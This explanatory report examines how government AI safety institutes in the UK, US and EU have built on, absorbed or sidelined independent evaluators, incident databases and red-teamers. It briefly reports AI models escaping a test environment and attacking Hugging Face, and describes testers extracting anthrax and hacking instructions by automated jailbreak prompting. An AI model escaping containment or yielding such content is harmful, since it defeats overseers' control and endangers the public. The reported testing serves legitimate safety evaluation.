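# How government AI safety bodies have affected the informal safety networks that came before them

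## What safety work existed before governments built AI safety bodies, and what could happen to it?

AI safety testing began largely outside government. Before late 2023, non-profit researchers tested AI models for dangerous abilities, volunteers catalogued AI failures, security researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, and companies met to agree safety practices. These people and organisations form the informal safety network, which does this work without a legal mandate. Governments then created official bodies (AI safety institutes and regulators with powers under AI laws) and gave them many of the same tasks. The official bodies had public money and, in some cases, legal force. They may have strengthened the informal network, absorbed it or pushed it aside, and the effect may differ between parts of the network and between countries.

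### The informal safety network

Independent evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and government that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was among the first to specialise in the most capable general-purpose models. It started in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Apollo Research in London, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, followed in 2023. Such evaluators choose what to investigate and can publish unfavourable findings about any model sold to the public, but they cannot make a developer show them more than it wants to.

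*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of outside testing and found that most evaluators worked through the same public interface as any customer. A few got access before launch, seldom by more than a few weeks, under confidential contracts whose terms the developer could shape. Other obstacles included tight limits on the number of queries and providers swapping in a weaker version of the model without telling anyone. Evaluators also have a reason to soften bad findings, since their next round of access depends on the developer's goodwill. The paper argues for much deeper access, and several of its co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in showing that current access is inadequate, but they also have first-hand knowledge of it that few others have.

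An incident database is a structured public record of harms or near-harms involving AI systems. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that work on the AI Incident Database began in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups. The database's editors can log whatever becomes public but cannot force companies to disclose what they know.

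Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, and a bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Software companies had used both for years before Twitter offered prizes in the summer of 2021 for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm. It was one of the first bounties to reward finding a social harm instead of a security hole. Outside testers look for failures that aren't on any checklist, but their results depend on their skill, and they have little legal protection. For example, a researcher might test whether a company notices when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. The test is worthless if the company knows who is running it, but running it unannounced may breach the terms of use. Without a safe harbour, which is a promise or law protecting good-faith researchers from legal action and account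 bans, the researcher bears that risk alone.

AI companies also formed industry forums. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop safety practices for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Competitors in a forum can write down common practices without waiting for a legislature, but they can't bind companies that don't join and have little power over a member that ignores what it signed.

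All of this depended on the AI companies' consent, which varied by company. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic built continuing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

### The size of the field

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that "only a few hundred" people worked on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes and non-profits. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is more than METR and Apollo combined, even at the top of both ranges. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

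The estimate is presented as rough and covers only a professional core. It excludes volunteers who edit incident records, academics who test public models and hobbyists who look for flaws. There is no matching count for 2022 or 2023. The closest evidence is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which said that only a small number of private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most such evaluation happened inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify it.

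The network is so small that a few departures could affect it substantially. If five people left Apollo for the UK institute, Apollo would lose between a quarter and a third of its staff, while the institute would grow by less than 5 percent.

### The official bodies

The bodies that matter most for the comparison are these:

- The UK institute. The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that began in April of that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
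- The US centre. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. By 12 October 2026 it had become CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026); the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.
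- The EU AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. The office gained its powers of enforcement over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.
- The first US state laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and it sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in the same year.

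### Testing by agreement and testing by compulsion

The UK institute tests AI systems by agreement with their developers. When it launched, the UK government wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Developers would share information voluntarily. The US centre also relies on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page calls "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators. Neither body has a legal remedy if a developer refuses, and in this one respect they are like METR.

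Unlike METR, a government can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and fund a large team without asking a donor or a developer for money. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests that the British and American safety bodies ran by agreement with developers found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

The EU AI Office can compel developers to act, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The office can first demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model directly and request access, including to source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusal. The office can then require the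 developer to correct a fault and, in serious cases, to restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In practice, the contrast is less sharp than the statute suggests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when those fail. These dialogues still differ from voluntary ones because a fine remains possible. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This bears directly on the informal network, because a regulator with strong powers and a small staff has an obvious reason to use people who already know how to test models.

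California's law falls in between. It requires developers to disclose and report information, and violations carry civil penalties, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. But it doesn't give the state the right to access and test models.

### Five possible outcomes

When an official body enters a field where an informal group is already at work, the group can meet with any of five outcomes.

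| Outcome | What the official body does | What becomes of the informal group |
|---|---|---|
| Built on | Uses or funds the group's existing work | Stays independent |
| Absorbed | Takes over the group's staff, tools or task, or takes control of them | Shrinks, closes or works under official direction |
| Sidelined | Attracts the access, attention, funding or influence that the group used to have | Continues with less of them |
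| Duplicated | Does the same work again without using what the group has done | Continues alongside an official version of itself |
| Left alone | Has no discernible effect on the group | Carries on, or changes for other reasons |

A government could build on a volunteer-run database of AI incidents by paying for its upkeep and using its records. It would absorb the database if it hired the editors and moved the records into a ministry. It would sideline the database, without closing it, if companies and journalists started reporting to the ministry and stopped answering the volunteers. A ministry would duplicate the database if it compiled its own list from the same news stories without consulting the volunteers' list. If it collected only confidential reports of a kind the volunteers never saw, it might not affect their work at all.

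These outcomes can overlap. An institute might pay an evaluator for one project and hire away its best researcher during the next, so that in the same year it both builds on the evaluator's work and partly absorbs it. None of the outcomes is inherently good or bad. Absorption can give researchers access to models they could not have got as outsiders. Duplication wastes effort when two bodies file the same press reports, but when two teams test the same model separately, each can catch the other's mistakes. The UK government promised in 2023 that its institute would work with existing organisations "to avoid duplication", but that is evidence only of its intention.

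### A before-and-after comparison

One way to tell the outcomes apart is to compare an informal group's staff, money, data, access to models, published output and choice of risks to study before and after the official body arrived.

The size of a government body's staff means little without knowing where they worked before. The UK institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading companies, according to the think tank CEPA. Hiring someone from a developer increases the number of people testing AI in the public interest, whereas hiring someone from Apollo takes them from a non-profit. Similarly, a group that wins a government grant but loses an equally large donation has no more money, though it now answers to a different funder. Access to models varies in depth and timing. Testers may be able to send questions to a finished product, read the model's intermediate reasoning, or inspect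 its internal workings, and they may get this access two months or two days before release.

The amount of safety data collected can rise while the amount published falls. The California Legislature exempted incident reports under SB 53 from the state's Public Records Act, so state officials may learn much more about AI failures without adding to the public record.

The choice of risks is the easiest of the six to overlook. NIST directs the US centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British institute's initial list also included psychological harm, discrimination and loss of human control over AI. An evaluator could keep its staff, budget and access but drop every subject that no agency will pay for. Its work would then have changed substantially, but the change would not appear in its accounts.

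### Why before and after do not establish cause

Even if the comparison shows a clear change, the official body may not have caused it. For one thing, both sides were responding to the same events. The minister who introduced the UK institute called the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The release also drew researchers and donors to the non-profits, so the two sectors might have grown at the same time even if neither had affected the other.

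Company policy is a second difficulty, and probably the most serious one for claims about access. If a developer admits an institute and turns away a non-profit, the institute may have displaced the non-profit, or the developer may have tightened its security and would have turned the non-profit away anyway. Philanthropists also change their priorities for their own reasons. AI progress affects the demand for testing too. CEPA recounts that in 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. An episode like that would increase demand for evaluators whatever governments did. Liability law was also changing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the result. McGregor argues that such verdicts make companies reluctant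 to write down the harm their products do. If companies share fewer incidents with volunteers after 2026, fear of liability may explain the change better than regulation does.

The timing makes before-and-after comparison even harder. The AI Incident Database had a usable baseline of about five years of work when the UK institute opened, but METR had little more than one. The Frontier Model Forum is younger than the British taskforce from which the institute grew, so it has hardly any earlier period to measure. And because the UK, the US and the EU all acted within about three months of each other, no large jurisdiction with a developed AI industry but no official body is available as a control.

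A claim that an official body caused a change needs a traceable link, such as a grant, a contract, a named person who changed jobs, or a clause in a statute that requires or forbids something. If only the timing fits, the cause is uncertain. Even a traceable link establishes only the immediate change. An institute that pays an evaluator for a test has caused the payment, but the evaluator might have found another funder and run the test anyway.

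## Why might a government body weaken voluntary safety work, or strengthen it?

A government body that starts testing AI models adds to the total amount of safety work, but it can also change how much work others do. If donors stop paying for a non-profit's tests because the state now runs similar ones, part of the gain disappears. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs if more donors give because the state has taken an interest, so that the total grows by more than the state's own contribution.

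### The crowding-out formula

A simple formula describes both effects:

total effort = V + (1 − c)G

Before the government acts, informal groups put in V units of voluntary effort. The government then adds G units, each of which reduces voluntary effort by c units (the crowding-out rate), so the informal groups end up doing V − cG. In an invented example, the groups start with 100 units of testing a year and a new institute adds 50.

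| c | Effect | Voluntary effort afterwards | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Crowding in | 110 | 160 |
| 0 | None | 100 | 150 |
| 0.4 | Partial crowding out | 80 | 130 |
| 1 | Full crowding out | 50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | More than full crowding out | 25 | 75 |

When c is between 0 and 1, the public gets more testing than before, but less than it paid for. When c is above 1, the public would have been better off if the government had done nothing. That could happen if an institute hired the one person who knew how to run a certain kind of test and the rest of the team then broke up.

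Growth in the field can hide crowding out. Suppose the institute adds 50 units, and the informal groups grow from 100 units to 120 but would have reached 150 without it. That is a loss of 30 units, so c is 30/50, or 0.6, even though every group's accounts show growth.

### Competition for staff

A government can raise money for testers faster than anyone can train them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 120 people test models in informal groups and a new institute has the money to hire 60. Only 20 suitable people are available elsewhere, so the other 40 come from the informal groups. The institute now has 60 testers and the groups have 80, for a total of 140. The government paid for 60 testers but the total rose by only 20, so c is 40/60, or about 0.67. Even if donors gave the groups enough money to replace those 40, the groups could only hire people back from the institute or leave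 the posts empty, and the total would still be 140.

Extra money in such a market tends to raise pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, a study of American research spending, found that a significant part of any increase in government funding goes into higher wages, because the supply of scientists responds little to pay. A non-profit that receives no public money has to match those wages or lose people.

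The supply of AI safety researchers is less fixed than this example assumes. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. That is growth of roughly 100 people a year, about as many as the UK institute's whole technical staff. An institute of that size could cause a serious shortage in its first year or two and a much milder one later, especially if it trains newcomers who go on to work for non-profits.

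### Donors and government grants

A foundation that pays for AI testing may decide, once a government institute opens, that its money would do more good elsewhere. In the classic economic theory, donors care only about how much of a service exists, not who pays for it, so they cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government spends (c = 1). Many donors also enjoy giving, or want others to see them give, and these motives bring c below 1.

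Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, measured how donations to a charity change when it receives a government grant. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, most of them in social services, from 1985 to 2002. Comparing grants with donations directly would have been misleading, because an event such as a hurricane increases both for a relief charity. They therefore used changes in the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much public money local charities get but shouldn't affect how much donors like those charities.

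In the simple comparison, donations hardly changed as grants rose. With the correction, they fell by about 76 cents for each dollar of grant. Reduced fundraising accounted for all of the fall. Charities cut fundraising by 14 cents per dollar of grant, and each dollar of fundraising would have brought in about $5.64, so they lost roughly 80 cents in donations. Donors themselves reacted to the grants by giving slightly more, about 4 cents per dollar. The 76-cent estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34.

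Other research is mixed on whether government grants reduce private donations. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) describes a study of more than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants, which compared charities that won with similar ones that lost. Winning increased a charity's total income and seemed to attract other money, most clearly for charities with incomes under £1 million. Small charities may gain the most because donors know little about them and treat a grant as a sign of quality. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) found that donations fell by an average of 64 cents per dollar of government support in experiments but rose by 6 cents in other studies.

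These results apply only in part to AI evaluators. An evaluator funded by a few large foundation grants has no mass appeal to cut back, though its director might still stop writing proposals once a government contract covers the payroll. Foundation staff who follow the field would also know about the contract, whereas Andreoni and Payne suspected that ordinary donors were often unaware of grants. Funders are therefore more likely to react directly in AI safety, but they could either withdraw support or give more because they see the contract as a sign of quality. The meta-analysis found crowding out more often in studies of direct government spending than in studies of subsidies to organisations, so the risk may be greater when a government opens its own institute than when it funds an existing evaluator.

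A government body could weaken incident databases if it led the volunteers who maintain them to give less time. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews research on volunteering and donations and finds little evidence, outside laboratory experiments, that government spending greatly reduces either. One study it describes, which followed 24 OECD countries from 1981 to 2000, did find that people were less likely to volunteer when social spending rose. But people who classify AI failures may respond differently from people who help at a food bank.

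### Access to models

Each outside tester takes up a developer's time and adds some risk that secrets will leak. A developer that already lets a government institute test its models may decide that is enough scrutiny and turn other testers away. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that no other independent body has achieved the UK institute's level of access before release.

That gap doesn't show that the institute took access from anyone. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have no special access afterwards. METR's access seems to have lapsed before the UK institute opened that November, although its predecessor, a taskforce, was already at work.

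By 2026, government and private testers were both gaining access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the US centre test models before release. In the same month, Apollo Research (2026) wrote that several developers were giving some outside evaluators access before release. That autumn, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work. Developers evidently don't have to choose between government testers and private ones.

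Developers may still give private testers less access. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now had days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection with capped queries that they shared with other testers. Competition between developers could explain the shorter periods without any government involvement. Security is another possible cause. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and concluded that developers restrict access because nobody has properly mapped or standardised the security risks. Google, a developer with a stake in the subject, supported the project.

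### Confidentiality

Government testers may have to keep results secret because a developer insists on it or because publishing them would help someone build a weapon. If they replace testers who published more, the public can learn less even as total testing increases.

Suppose informal groups do 100 units of testing and publish 80 percent of it, while a new institute does 50 units and publishes 20 percent. If each unit of the institute's testing displaces 0.8 units of the groups' testing (c = 0.8), the groups fall to 60 units and total testing rises to 110. Published work falls from 80 units to 58, a loss of more than a quarter. These figures are invented, and real outside evaluators also work under confidential contracts, so the actual difference in openness may be smaller. Methods can be secret too. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK institute assessed 30 models in two years, but that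 official bodies and outside evaluators don't always share how they test. Outsiders can't repeat a test or find its mistakes without knowing the method.

### When a norm becomes a minimum

Before a law exists, a developer can't be sure how much testing will satisfy its staff, the public and legislators, so it may do more than it needs to. Once a law lists the required tests, the developer knows when it can stop testing.

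The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from child care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, they only counted the parents who collected their children late. For the next 12 weeks, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late.

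Late pick-ups at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine applied, and averaged about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres with no fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have feared some unspecified penalty for coming late too often, then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small charge. Or they may have stopped seeing lateness as abusing a teacher's kindness and started seeing it as buying an extra service. In a related experiment, people who earned a tiny sum for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were offered no such payment. A government that offered volunteers a token fee for incident reports might have the same problem.

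The day-care result may not be robust. When Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation in online surveys for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, respondents predicted they would be late less often if there was a fine. Such predictions are weaker evidence than a count of actual late arrivals, but the disagreement is a reason for caution.

AI developers also face much larger penalties than the parents did. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A developer is unlikely to accept losing a share of its worldwide turnover as the price of breaking the law, so the study gives little reason to expect that AI laws will increase violations. The study is more relevant to safety work beyond what the law requires. A company lawyer who can cite a definite legal standard has a new argument against optional tests, and companies may not resume their voluntary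 work if the law is later repealed.

Rules can also lead people to focus on the wrong tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Demand, legal protection, tools and recognition

Governments can create demand for independent evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans that could add to that demand. While experts are scarce, much of the new money may go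 into higher fees, and testing will grow only as fast as evaluators can train people. Evaluators hired by the companies they examine would depend on them for income as well as access.

A government could strengthen informal safety work considerably without testing any models itself. Legal protection costs it very little, and a safe harbour could persuade researchers to run tests they had avoided. The crowding-out formula handles this case badly, because voluntary effort rises while G, the government's own contribution, stays close to zero.

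Shared tools help when a test is too expensive for any one group. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a hard cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A public body could buy a set once and let several evaluators use it under supervision. But if every evaluator relies on the same test, they will all miss the same failures.

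Official recognition can help an unfamiliar evaluator win access and funding, much as the lottery grants seem to have helped small charities. It matters more when people disagree about whom to trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Government approval might protect an evaluator from such attacks. But a government could also withhold approval from evaluators whose politics it dislikes, which would leave them worse off than if no official list existed.

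### Evidence for each mechanism

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same visible result. For example, a non-profit may shrink because it lost staff, donors or access. Distinguishing between these causes requires more specific evidence.

| Mechanism | Evidence that would count | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for staff | Named testers move to the institute and their old employer drops planned work | Departures while AI companies are also recruiting heavily |
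| Donors withdraw | A funder gives the institute as its reason for ending a grant | A funder cuts its whole AI programme |
| Government-only access | A developer admits the institute and refuses an evaluator it used to admit, with no change in its security rules | A developer tightens access for everyone |
| Confidentiality | Tests that a group used to publish continue inside the institute, unpublished | A developer's contract stops the group from publishing |
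| Norm becomes minimum | Developers that did more than a new law requires cut back to its level | Developers outside the law's reach make the same cuts |
| New demand | A developer hires an evaluator to meet a specific requirement | The two were already negotiating |
| Grants and contracts | A group's income and output rise more than those of similar applicants that missed out | A grant replaces a donation of the same size |
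| Legal protection | Researchers publish tests that they had shelved on legal advice | Reports increase because more models are on sale |
| Shared tools | Outside groups use official tools in tests they could not previously afford | Many people download the tools |
| Official recognition | A funder or developer cites an evaluator's official status when choosing it | The evaluator was already the favourite |

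### How the rules themselves change

Government action can also change the rules and habits the informal network works under. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four ways this happens. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

- **Displacement:** new rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly. An official testing standard would displace an industry forum's guide if companies gradually stopped using the guide.
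- **Layering:** new rules join the old ones. A legal duty to publish a safety framework might sit on top of an earlier voluntary promise to do so.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. An agreement that gives evaluators two weeks with each model covers less of what the model can do as models become more capable.
- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same but people put them to a new use. A regulator might judge companies against a guide that they had written for their own engineers.

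Mahoney and Thelen argue that the likely type of change depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block it and on how much freedom the rules leave to those who apply them. In their account, when defenders are strong, strict rules tend to lead to layering and loose rules to drift. When defenders are weak, strict rules tend to lead to displacement and loose rules to conversion.

Voluntary safety norms are loose, and non-profits can rarely stop a government from reinterpreting them, so Mahoney and Thelen's theory points towards conversion. Drift is more likely for access agreements, because developers can block changes they dislike. Comparing the text of successive agreements with the testing they allowed would help to identify drift. If the terms stayed the same while the tests covered less, the official body may have had nothing to do with the decline. But Mahoney and Thelen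 built their theory largely on public institutions such as pensions and electoral systems, and it doesn't measure how much safety work anyone gains or loses.

### Steering through intermediaries

A government can also pursue its aims through organisations that already exist. Abbott and Snidal call this orchestration in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*. They studied private standards for international business and argued that states did too little to support and steer them. In directive orchestration, a state uses its authority, for example by making official benefits depend on meeting a private standard. In facilitative orchestration, it offers softer help such as money, advice or endorsement.

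*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2016) contrasts delegation with orchestration. A government that delegates gives an organisation authority it can take back, as an agency would if it licensed an evaluator, set its tests and could revoke the licence. A government that orchestrates has no such control, so it looks for organisations that already share its goal and helps them pursue it. An institute would be orchestrating if it lent an evaluator secure computers and left it free to choose its tests and publish the results.

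The shortage of experts blurs this distinction. Abbott and colleagues point out that governments rarely cancel contracts with failing weapons suppliers, because they have few alternatives. Similarly, if only two or three evaluators could run a required test, threatening to revoke a licence would have little effect, and the regulator would have to persuade them instead. Orchestration can also fail, because the organisations that share a government's goals may not be able to do the work, in which case official support creates only an appearance of oversight.

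Tight control can also destroy the independence that the government wanted from an outside organisation. Abbott and colleagues argue that delegation tends to fail when an organisation's value depends on its independence, as an evaluator's does. The official body's own independence matters too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator directed by the centre would find it harder to persuade the public that its findings were free of political influence.

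## Did the UK's AI Security Institute take over from independent evaluators or build on them?

The UK institute has a longer record than any other government AI safety body, so it offers the best evidence of how such a body affects independent evaluators. It has mostly built on their work. It recruited some researchers who had worked at non-profits, but it also took on evaluators as partners and made its main testing tool available for free. Its clearest negative effect was on people who study bias in AI, a subject the institute took up in 2023 and ministers removed from its work in 2025.

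### Staff and money

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the institute, the government department responsible for AI employed one specialist in frontier models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth tracked the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience with frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that this total had risen from three years to more than 50 after 11 weeks (first progress report, 2023) and to 150 by the end of October (second progress report, 2023).

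The taskforce said its first researchers had worked at two companies (Microsoft and DeepMind), two non-profits (the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research) and a university group (the Center for Human-Compatible AI). Some of the informal network's expertise therefore moved into government within three months. But the taskforce didn't disclose how many people came from each place, or whether they had left those jobs to join.

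The senior staff came mainly from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. One exception was Rumman Chowdhury, who joined to work on social harms. She was the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, the institute then recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and took on 23 more researchers. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the technical team at more than 30 people in May 2024.

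The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues had reported more than 100 technical staff alone, so the two figures may cover different groups of staff. Below the senior level, the maximum pay is £145,000 a year, which is far less than AI companies offer but possibly enough to outbid a charity or a university.

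Staff also leave the institute, and they talk of a government "tour of duty". Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA about it while founding an AI company in San Francisco. There is no count of where leavers go, but if some went to non-profits, the institute would be training people for the informal network as well as drawing on it.

The UK government started the taskforce with £100 million. The Star put the government's total backing at £360 million by May 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Neither figure has a stated time period, so the £66 million annual budget that the institute reported earlier is still the best guide to its yearly spending. At that rate, the new £120 million would last almost two years.

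### Partners, contracts and grants

The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023. One of them, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing data and models securely, listed the others. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, worked on risks from models slightly more advanced than any then in use. Apollo worked on loss of human control, and the security company Trail of Bits worked on cyberattacks. Others included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the research institute RAND.

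These groups stayed independent, so the arrangement fits the definition of building on informal work. The partnership gave Apollo official recognition when it was only months old. That may have helped it raise money or gain access to models, but its later growth coincided with a general surge of interest in AI safety.

The taskforce came closer to absorbing one partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that involves the public in decisions about technology. Its two founders joined the taskforce on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. A small organisation that lends out both its founders loses much of its capacity until they return.

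The taskforce did not disclose in its progress reports what it paid each partner or who had the right to publish the results. When the UK government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, it promised to support private evaluation companies, not compete with them. The partnerships are consistent with that promise, but it is impossible to tell how much business the evaluators gained without knowing the value of the contracts.

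The institute later added grants and prizes. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, its technology chief, described an open call for research collaborators, funding for work on systemic risks and a bounty for new tests. That May, the government had announced £8.5 million for the systemic-risk grants. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It started at £15 million, some of which came from charities and companies, including Anthropic.

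These sums are small compared with £360 million, and they pay mostly for new research rather than routine tests of new models. They are also announced amounts, which can differ from what the institute eventually spends. A proper estimate of crowding out would require knowing how much each evaluator received and how much its other funders gave before and after, but neither is public in a usable form.

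### What Inspect made possible

Inspect is the software in which the institute writes its tests. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what happened. It can also give the model tools for a long task, such as finding a hidden file on a practice computer network, or use a second model to grade written answers. Without such software, each group has to write its own before it can test anything.

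The institute released Inspect for free in May 2024. Six months later, Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, and the institute published dozens of ready-made tests to run on it. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its evaluations.

Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, has replaced at least one tool built by an independent evaluator. METR had developed its own platform, Vivaria, but now recommends Inspect for new projects. METR chose to switch and can modify the software, so this is closer to building on independent evaluators than to taking over from them. An evaluator that no longer maintains its own platform can spend that time designing tests. It also becomes somewhat dependent on the institute, although Inspect is open source, so anyone can copy it and continue developing it if the institute abandons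 it.

Groups that share Inspect are less likely to all miss the same failure than groups that share the ready-made tests, because they can use the platform to test for completely different things. The evaluators' main difficulty is that they need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and Inspect does not change that.

### How a pre-release test works

The institute needs a developer's consent to test its model. By 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the institute access to models before release, according to CEPA. The institute concentrates on models it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, with the computing power used in training as a rough guide.

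The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. In the lightest, software gives the model many questions and tasks, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, testers spend another week or two testing the model by hand to find out how much it can do. For the most serious concerns, experts attack the model over several weeks and may also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help.

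Running these levels one after another would take a month or more. Outsiders seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch, so the deepest tests may not be finished in time. The institute called the scheme its "ideal end state" in 2024, so actual tests may be less orderly.

The Star describes testers trying to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. According to CEPA, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. The institute can't require developers to fix what it finds, and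 they don't tell it how they trained their leading models.

Some government agencies also see the results, but the public sees much less. Ilott and Leung wrote that the AI Security Institute could not publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models over two years, the institute acknowledged that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of that testing. The report combines results to show general trends, so it is of limited use for comparing developers.

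Inspect and many of the institute's tests are open, but Ilott and Leung themselves mention "proprietary tools", and The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private. CEPA is therefore too generous when it credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings through Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary.

The institute can publish quickly when both it and the developer want to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It has also tested models jointly with its American counterpart, and in late 2024 the two published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

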